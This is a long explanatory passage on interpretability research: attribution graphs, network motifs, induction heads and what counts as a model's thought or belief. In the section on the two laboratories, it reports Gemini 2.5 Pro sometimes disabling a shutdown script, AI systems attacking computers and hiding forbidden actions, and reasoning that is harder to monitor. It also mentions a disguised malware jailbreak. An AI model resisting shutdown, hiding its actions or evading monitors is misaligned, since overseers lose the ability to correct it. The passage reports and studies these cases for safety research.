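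They first suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unaffected. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

Suppression alone is not very specific evidence, since damaging any necessary part of a model will change its answer. The researchers therefore also swapped one state's features for another's. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding features for California. Then they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

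To produce that answer, the later layers must have taken the state from the features that the researchers changed and found its capital. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain the result. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but they needed stronger interventions, perhaps because the features for those places fit less naturally into a circuit for US states.

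The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Haiku computed and used it within a single forward pass, so no one reading the output could observe this intermediate step. The swap doesn't measure how much the ordinary answer depends on the two steps and how much on the shortcut, because the researchers set the strength of the California features themselves. The researchers describe their cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context but not how common it is.

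### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the other example, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to complete the rhyming couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model was improvising, since a model that produces one token at a time could write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

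The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after the first line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. These features then promoted "rabbit" as the last word of that line.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break, which suggests that the model chooses the word there and doesn't choose again as it writes.

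The model also chose earlier words partly to reach the rhyme it had chosen. In the graph for "like", the fourth word from the end, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to a different transition that suited "habit".

The researchers then injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One injection of "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature probably represents the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

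Haiku holds "Texas" only long enough to predict the next token, whereas the planned rhyme lasts through several forward passes. The rhyme can persist without appearing in the text because attention lets later positions read what the model computed at the line break. A result from the upper layers still can't return to the lower ones, but the upper layers at each new position can keep using the planned rhyme.

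It is less clear how often the model plans this way. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, their dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may have improvised. The 70% figure shows that Haiku can follow a rhyme placed at the line break, but not how often it puts one there on its own.

### How much the graphs miss

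Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the transcoders are inaccurate. Their average reconstruction error was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. In a representative graph for the smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back through features to the tokens of the prompt. The rest began in error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace only 37%.

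Error terms are especially common on unusual text, where a dictionary trained on ordinary text does badly. For example, Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled letters and odd capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features. This is unfortunate because jailbreaks are one of the things safety researchers most want to explain.

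Another gap comes from holding the attention patterns fixed. The graphs show what information attention moves but not why. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction but omits that the head attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. When Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on the correct option but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

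*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method a few months later to explain attention patterns and include them in the graphs. This makes the graphs much more complicated. An attention score is the dot product of a query from one position and a key from another, so its contributions come from pairs of features. If 100 features are active at each position, a single score in one head involves 10,000 pairs.

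The standard graphs also leave out inactive features, although keeping a feature inactive can be an important part of a computation. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress features for being unable to answer. A researcher who wants to know why the model answered a question about an obscure person when it should have declined has to think to look for features that should have been active but weren't.

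A replacement model may also use different mechanisms from the original, even where it reconstructs the activations well. The researchers checked this by making the same small changes in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. Predictions about individual connections were more accurate. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which connections matter, but they don't reliably predict exact effects many layers away.

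Most of these figures come from Anthropic's models, but other people can now examine the method on models with public weights. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, several groups have re-implemented the method, and one library supports versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may reproduce a behaviour perfectly. For example, suppose a model has to decide whether exactly one of two statements is true. It could check whether at least one is true and whether both are true, and answer yes if at least one is but not both. Or it could check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and answer yes in either case. The two circuits give the same answer in all four possible cases, so a researcher cannot tell from the behaviour which one the model uses.

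Interventions help, because forcing "both are true" on would change the answer in only one of the circuits. But a large network may contain signals that match the intermediate steps of both. It may also have two routes to the same answer, each sufficient by itself. Two researchers could then each keep only one route, a different one in each case, find that the model still answers correctly, and publish a circuit that leaves out half of the mechanism.

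Attribution graphs already have this problem, because their structure depends on the choice of transcoder. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces this chain to features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph also contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthen each other over successive layers. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents the model.

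In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data could in principle single out one value for it. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that common questions in interpretability may fail this condition, and that this helps explain why the field is prone to false discoveries. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and even some methods that test for causes can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

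Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. The California swap comes close to such a test, because it compares two explanations, only one of which predicts "Sacramento". The result is good evidence that features for the state play the role shown in the graph. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the graph, since many different circuits could include the same step.

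### Two laboratories change course

Anthropic's case studies were part of a larger ambition to break a network into understandable parts and use them to explain all of its behaviour. By the end of 2026, two of the laboratories that had worked hardest on this had turned mainly to other work.

Google DeepMind's team announced its decision in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and thought a nearly complete account of a large model was still far out of reach. Dictionaries have errors that show no sign of disappearing, and superposition may spread a feature over several layers. When a researcher removes a component, later components make up for it, so the removal gives misleading evidence about what the component does. The behaviour that most needs explaining has also become more complicated.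 An attribution graph covers one forward pass, but an AI agent that uses tools and writes long chains of thought makes thousands of them.

The team also found that simpler methods often work. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer environment where it would eventually be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers investigated by reading its chain of thought and changing its instructions, without needing to trace a circuit. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused by two instructions it couldn't follow at once. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. The team now recommends choosing a concrete task related to safety, trying the easiest methods first and judging new methods by whether they do better on that task.

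Reading the chain of thought works only if it contains the relevant reasoning, and doubts that it will were among Anthropic's reasons for its own change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Recent incidents, in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions, have also created demand for investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

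Anthropic therefore remains interested in what happens inside its models. Lindsey argues that developing and using monitors that inspect activations directly becomes more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Leo Gao, who supports the older aim, disputes this pessimism in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao points to steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model, including recent work on training models to have sparse circuits. Gao thinks the work should continue mainly because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. DeepMind's team had considered models designed to be interpretable and saw no sign that they would become cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones, so the disagreement is largely about cost. Cammarata's case for neurons suggests another approach,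 which would let researchers study the original network without a replacement model.

It is also unclear what would count as a full understanding. A reply to Gao's post argues that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, because it has absorbed so much detail from the world. A more modest aim would be that a person could answer any particular question about the system, given enough time.

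Other critics object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. One commenter on DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and feared that demanding such predictions drives people away from important science. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. DeepMind's team calls ambitious work one bet among several and doesn't think it should stop, but argues that an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere.

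How complete an account must be depends partly on its purpose. The California swap supports the claim that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step, even though most of the graph remains unexplained. Showing that a model did *not* represent something is much harder. For example, awareness of being tested could affect an answer through an error term, an attention pattern or a feature that nobody has labelled. Partial methods can provide evidence against this, but ruling it out would take a nearly complete account, a goal that both laboratories have stopped putting first.

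## Motifs: patterns that recur across circuits

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, and a large model must contain an enormous number of circuits. If many of them share a few patterns of connection, called motifs, then understanding a motif once makes every circuit that contains it easier to understand.

### Wiring patterns in cells and food webs

The idea of a motif comes from systems biology. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues defined it in *Network motifs* (2002) as a pattern of connections that occurs significantly more often in a real network than in randomised versions of it. The networks they studied included genes that regulate one another, a worm's nerve cells, food webs and electronic circuits.

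There are 13 ways to connect three nodes with arrows and 199 ways to connect four. Milo and colleagues counted how often each pattern occurred in a real network, then compared the counts with those in shuffled networks, usually 1,000 of them. The shuffling kept the number of arrows into and out of every node, because a gene that regulates many others will take part in many small patterns by chance. A pattern qualified as a motif if a shuffled network had less than a 1% chance of containing it at least as often as the real one.

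Their best-known motif is the feedforward loop, in which X acts on Y, and both X and Y act on Z. The gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* contained 40 of these loops, while the shuffled versions contained 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The worm's nervous system also had more of these loops than expected, but food webs had fewer. Milo and colleagues suggested that genes and nerve cells share motifs because both networks process information, whereas food webs carry energy.

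They also suggested that the loop filters out brief signals. If Z needs both X and Y, and Y takes time to build up, a short pulse from X ends before Z can switch on. But the wiring alone doesn't determine this function, because if either X or Y were enough to activate Z, the same loop would respond to the pulse at once.

Later work gives more reasons for caution. *Network motifs come in sets* (2009) shows that shuffling one connection of a feedforward loop in the *E. coli* network destroys the loop and creates one each of the network's three other three-node patterns. An excess of loops and a shortage of the other patterns are therefore largely the same finding. *Node-Specific Triad Pattern Mining for Complex-Network Analysis* (2014) found that a few nodes account for most of the excess loops in two gene networks, so the loop may matter less to the whole system than its frequency suggests.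 Milo and colleagues acknowledged that the method can also miss important but rare patterns.

### Rotated curves and dog heads

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks. They studied InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the cat-and-car neuron, and kept seeing the same abstract patterns in its circuits. They thought motifs might eventually prove more important than individual circuits.

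One of these patterns is equivariance, in which a network has several transformed copies of the same feature. InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors, each for a different angle. As a picture of a curve rotates, one detector stops responding and the next one starts. Simpler detectors in the previous layer excite a curve detector if they respond to a similar angle and inhibit it if they respond to the opposite one. Rotating this pattern of weights gives roughly the weights of the next detector, so someone who understands one of the ten largely understands the others.

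Another is the union of cases. InceptionV1 detects dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other over three layers. A later neuron then responds to either. The network could have looked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, which would have been simpler but less precise. (A neuron that acquired its cases one after another, through recursive generalization, might look much the same once training has finished.)

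These motifs are more loosely defined than the biological ones. Neither has a fixed number of nodes, and the researchers identified them by eye, without checking whether they appeared more often than in a shuffled network. The researchers also listed superposition as a motif, although it is more a way of storing features than a pattern of wiring.

They described their evidence that the same circuits form in different networks as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four kinds of vision network. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), the same group reported at least some equivariance in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images.

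### Completing a repeated phrase

The best-studied motif in language models is induction, which continues a repeated sequence. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the model predicts B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads that does this. Their example is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which the circuit continues with "sat". If each word is one token, it works as follows:

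1. A head in an earlier layer attends from every position to the one before it and copies across which token it finds there. The vector at "sat" now contains the information "the previous token was *cat*".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer forms a query that amounts to "which position comes just after *cat*?" The key at "sat" matches, because the earlier head has supplied the necessary information.
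3. The later head, called the induction head, copies the token it attends to. This raises the logit of "sat".

Suppose the match gives "sat" an attention score of 4 and the other eight positions, including the full stop, score 0. The softmax then gives "sat" a weight of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 8), or about 87%. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to "on", then "the", then "mat".

The circuit needs two layers because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output. Consistent with this, Olsson and colleagues had previously found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

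When the current token has not appeared before, the induction head has nothing to match, but its attention weights must still add up to one. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that such heads then often attend to the first token of the text.

Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice. They check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and whether it makes the model more likely to repeat that token. Knowledge of English can't help with this, so a head that passes must be following a rule that works for any pair of tokens.

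"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads provide most of a model's in-context learning, meaning its ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. The paper examines 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When a change to the architecture shifted when the heads formed, the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

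For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour because the mechanism is much harder to trace in a large model with MLPs. If a head in such a model passes the random-token test, this shows that the behaviour recurs, but the behaviour might depend on more than the simple pair of heads.

### A default answer and what suppresses it

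In another pattern, a model prepares a response by default and evidence suppresses it. The clearest example involves whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or replies that it lacks the information. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name, but it answered "Basketball" when they asked about Michael Jordan.

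The attribution graph for Batkin contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant excite this group directly, so the model tends to decline by default. "Unknown name" features also excite the group, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. Other features push the model to name a sport, but they are too weak to outweigh the "can't answer" features.

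Features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the conversation format adds 3 to "can't answer" and the model declines if the total exceeds 2. An unknown name adds 2, so the total for Batkin is 5 and the model declines. If the known-answer features subtract 6 for Jordan, the total is −3 and the model answers.

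Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing these features. When they activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Contrary to prediction, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

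The circuit can also fail without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. In the made-up numbers, they might contribute −2.5, bringing the total down to 0.5 and letting the model answer. Recognising the name was enough to suppress the default, so the model guessed a plausible title even though it had no correct one. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined.

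The misfire suggests that the circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. Their results agree with earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

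### Has anyone counted them?

Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed default by eye while studying many graphs. They also noticed feedforward loops, including one in the Dallas example, where the Dallas features promote "Austin" both directly and through the Texas features.

*Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* counts such patterns directly, using Milo and colleagues' method on 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia. Every graph had more feedforward loops than shuffled graphs did, by 25.7 standard deviations on average. For one prompt, graphs from Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B had similar mixtures of three-node patterns. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with heavy help from a language model. The counts also have problems, though the rejection doesn't make them wrong.

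According to the post, connections in the shuffled graphs run only from earlier to later layers, so these graphs can't contain cycles or pairs of features that act on each other. Yet the post also reports that the real graphs have significantly fewer of both than the shuffled ones, so the shuffled graphs probably did contain backward connections. This would exaggerate the excess of feedforward loops in the real graphs. Three nodes that are all connected to one another must form a feedforward loop if every arrow points forwards, but a quarter of such triangles would be cycles if the arrows pointed at random.

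The choice of transcoder can also create feedforward loops. When a graph contains near-copies of a feature in successive layers, as with the chain of Copenhagen features, the copies tend to take input from the same source, and the later copies also take input from the earlier ones. The post compares graphs of the same 21 prompts made with a separate transcoder for each layer and with a cross-layer transcoder. The feedforward loop was the most prominent pattern in all 21 graphs made with separate transcoders, but a simple chain of three features was more prominent than the loop in 13 of those made with the cross-layer transcoder.

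This kind of count would miss both motifs described above. Standard attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they omit the matching step in induction. The suppressed default depends on one connection being negative, but the count ignores signs, which leaves just two arrows pointing to the same feature. A fair test would need signed graphs that also explain attention, such as a signed version of the graphs built by Kamath and colleagues. It would also need shuffled graphs that respect the order of the layers.

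*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) uses "motif" for patterns of tokens that occur together near a feature's activations, not for patterns of causal connections. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that extracted circuits have an average structural similarity of 67% across model families, but it compares whole circuits rather than counting motifs.

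Even within one model, a pattern may turn up in many circuits because they all contain the same parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits for different tasks shared most of their parts. With one standard extraction method, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the few attention heads common to the tasks had general-purpose roles. If one induction head appears in the circuits for six tasks, the model may have learned that pattern only once.

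Any count of motifs also depends on the method used to extract the circuits, even before any shuffling. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts that appear in either circuit. Two methods applied to the same task gave an overlap of only 0.23, while one of those methods gave an overlap of 0.56 between different tasks.

### The same arrangement with different content

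A motif describes how a computation is arranged, not what it is about. The heads that complete "The cat" with "sat" would continue a repeated telephone number in the same way. Haiku's known-entity circuit contains two defaults, one about whether a name is unfamiliar and one about whether to decline a question. Researchers have described a similar arrangement in the gate features involved when a model detects a concept injected into its activations. Knowing that evidence has suppressed a default therefore reveals little about what the model is representing. To learn that, a researcher still has to identify the features, which is an uncertain process.

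Knowing the arrangement helps to predict errors. A suppressed default will fail when something that resembles the right evidence switches it off, as the familiar name did in the Karpathy case. Induction will push a model towards the wrong word when a phrase returns with a new ending, for instance if the second "cat" in the story is followed by "slept". A researcher who recognises either motif can test for such failures before identifying every feature in the circuit.

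## When an internal representation counts as a thought

Claims about what a model is thinking usually rest on an argument of this kind:

1. A feature for X is active in the model.
2. The feature's activity carries information about X.
3. Later computation uses that information.
4. Therefore, the model is thinking about X.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, its Texas features fit all three premises, and it seems fair to say that the model is thinking about Texas. Other cases are less clear, because each premise can look true when it is false. Even when the argument shows that a model is thinking about Texas, it doesn't show that the model thinks Dallas is in Texas, which is the kind of thing people often want to know.

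### From an active feature to a representation

A researcher has to know that a feature is for X before saying that a feature for X is active. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also respond to the Golden Gate Bridge. To rule this out, Anthropic's researchers checked that Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature activates most strongly only when the input contains that bridge.

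A label can also correctly describe when a feature is active but be wrong about what it represents. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) discusses a "sycophancy" feature in the same model, which is active when the model is being sycophantic. People can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so the feature may only indicate that the model is behaving sycophantically, not that it is thinking about sycophancy. A dictionary entry that is easy to label also need not reflect anything the model has learned, since dictionaries trained on networks with random weights contain easily labeled entries too.

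Carrying information is a weak condition. Smoke carries information about fire, to use a traditional example that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) repeats, but smoke has no thoughts about fire. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, shows how to measure such information with a probe. If Z is a property such as the number of a sentence's subject, and h stands for the model's activations on a set of sentences, the information that h carries about Z is

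I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before looking at the activation and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the sentences have plural subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences shows that at most about 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

A good probe score is weak evidence by itself that a representation counts as a thought. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as an unsolved problem the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptic who compares language models to climate models. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, and a classifier with the right background knowledge could still find them in its numbers, but we wouldn't say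 on that basis that the climate model understands jet streams.

Harding's test for whether a model uses information about a property is to weaken that information, leave information about other properties almost unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses the subject's number, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output may be worse, but the model still has the number right, so the intervention has disturbed something else. By this standard, the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied in Gemma-2-9B is a doubtful case, because nearly all the answers that changed went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts.

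Thoughts can also be mistaken. Harding therefore adds a condition missing from the usual argument, that the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation towards "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success on a particular task. Harding regards the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

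It can be hard to say what counts as a mistake. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds weakly to similar bridges, which could be an error or could mean that the feature represents something broader than one bridge. One possible answer, which Beckmann and Queloz describe, is that a feature represents whatever training selected it to represent. If training strengthened this feature because it helped to predict text about the Golden Gate Bridge, its response to another bridge is an error. This is reasonable in principle, but researchers rarely know why training strengthened a particular feature.

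### Concepts and propositions

Features mostly correspond to concepts, such as Texas or capital cities, but thinking *that* something is so requires a proposition, which can be true or false. Chalmers points out that when the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a system could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

A system that represents the proposition that a war has started might believe it, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it to work out what would follow. Philosophers call these relations propositional attitudes. Chalmers argues that researchers need to identify them as well as the propositions themselves, because a system's goals and its picture of the world explain what it does. The long-term aim would be a "thought logging" system that lists a model's attitudes as it runs. During a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence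 (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

Existing methods each provide part of such a log. A sparse autoencoder can list active concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show how they combine, and its dictionary could not have an entry for every proposition. Probes can detect some propositions directly. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained probes to tell whether a statement such as "the chest contains the key" was true, false or undecided at a given point in a text. Training such probes requires knowing in advance which propositions to look for and whether they are true, and the method works only for something like belief. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences and can mention goals and probabilities, but it is often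 incomplete or inaccurate.

Another method is to edit facts in the model. Researchers found the layers of GPT-J that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed them so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if it had acquired a new belief. But Chalmers notes that it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had created a link only from the tower to Rome, while we would expect a person who believed the tower was in Rome to make the connection in both directions.

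### Who bit whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words and can activate the same features for dogs, men and biting. To represent the difference, a model has to bind each participant to its role.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared sentences such as these:

- The lawyer saved the author.
- The author was saved by the lawyer.
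- The author saved the lawyer.

Two sentences can describe the same event in different grammar, or share the same grammar but reverse who did what to whom. Denning and colleagues found that in four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, the overall similarity between sentence vectors reflected the grammar and not these roles. People's judgments of similarity did reflect the roles. The study also found little sign of the roles in any subset of the hidden units, but some attention heads captured the roles reliably whatever the grammar.

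These models can therefore work out the roles, but the roles have little effect on the sentence vector. The models are also old, and overall similarity is a crude measure, since a small difference between two vectors can have a large effect on later layers. A model may not need to store who saved whom in the sentence vector if its attention heads can find the answer when a question comes up.

Most other experiments on binding use lists of pairs. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and someone else lives in France, the model has to track which name goes with which country. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who found that when a model binds two things, their vectors share values in a "binding subspace". Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to compare their values in this subspace. Together, the probes let them read off complete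 propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for simple, fixed kinds of statement, but it shows how a list of concepts might become a list of propositions.

The tag may represent just an item's place in the order. If a text lists which fruit is in each of three boxes, a model asked about the second box can retrieve the second fruit. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that language models encode this order in their middle layers and later move the information to the last token position, where they use it to retrieve the answer.

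In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether order is enough. In their main example, one text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last position of the second text into the model's run on the first. The model's new answer depends on what that vector contains.

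| Mechanism | What the copied vector contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that includes Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

"Pie" was also the answer the model was about to give in the second text, so the researchers checked separately that the vector contained a pointer and not just the answer. A model needs pointers because attention at each word covers only the text up to that word. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so when the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't find Tim by searching the names' vectors for tea.

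With 20 groups of items in the text, the small Gemma 2 model relied almost entirely on position for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many of its other answers were items near the right position. The other two mechanisms partly compensated for this. A formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

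A model could therefore represent Ann, pie and jam correctly but still connect Ann to the wrong food, and a log of its active features would not show the mistake.

A model can correctly represent which things belong together without representing the role each one plays. Sometimes the roles are obvious from the things themselves, as when Ann loves pie or a person lives in a country. But a tag that only places a dog and a man in the same event doesn't specify which one bit the other. A model can't rely on word order alone to tell them apart, because "The man was bitten by the dog" puts the man first. The attention heads that Denning and colleagues found are more direct evidence about roles, though they don't show how a current model uses those roles in its later reasoning.

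### Believed, doubted or made up

A model can represent a proposition with every part in the right place and still not believe it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state that marks sentences as true or false would count as something like belief. They propose four conditions, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

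- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- Coherence: the marks fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets "true", then "Paris is not in France" should get "false", and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the marks guide the model's output as beliefs would.

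Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on it. An economist can offer someone a dollar if one event happens or a dollar if another does, and see which bet they choose. A model can't collect the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would want it. (AI agents now provide much more behaviour to study than models did in 2024, but their actions still depend on their goals as well as their beliefs.)

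No single condition is enough. An earlier study trained probes that distinguished true from false statements with high accuracy, but its data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is no better than guessing. The probes had learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original data.

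Another group had searched for coherent marks without using truth labels. But many properties besides truth are coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein mention being true in some other possible world and being believed by most Westerners. A direction that tracks what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could also pass a coherence test perfectly, since in the stories Holmes either lives in Baker Street or he doesn't.

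There is also some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this weak evidence, since better methods might find a common representation that a search for a single direction misses.

One way to test whether a model uses a representation as a thought is to change the representation and see whether the model makes the mistake that should follow. Suppose one record player costs $50 and a similar one costs $75, and a researcher pushes the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false. If the model then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, the representation is playing the role of a belief. The test is harder when the model's aim is unknown, because an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from representing the truth accurately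 but will give different answers.

A single direction may not be enough to capture whether a model treats a claim as true. Suppose a model is writing a story in which Sydney is the capital of Australia. It needs to track that this is true in the story, so that a character who wants to see parliament flies to Sydney, and false in reality, in case the user asks. A probe that gives one reading, true or false, can't capture both. A reading halfway between true and false is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model represents the claim as uncertain, that it hasn't assessed the claim, or that the probe doesn't work on such sentences.

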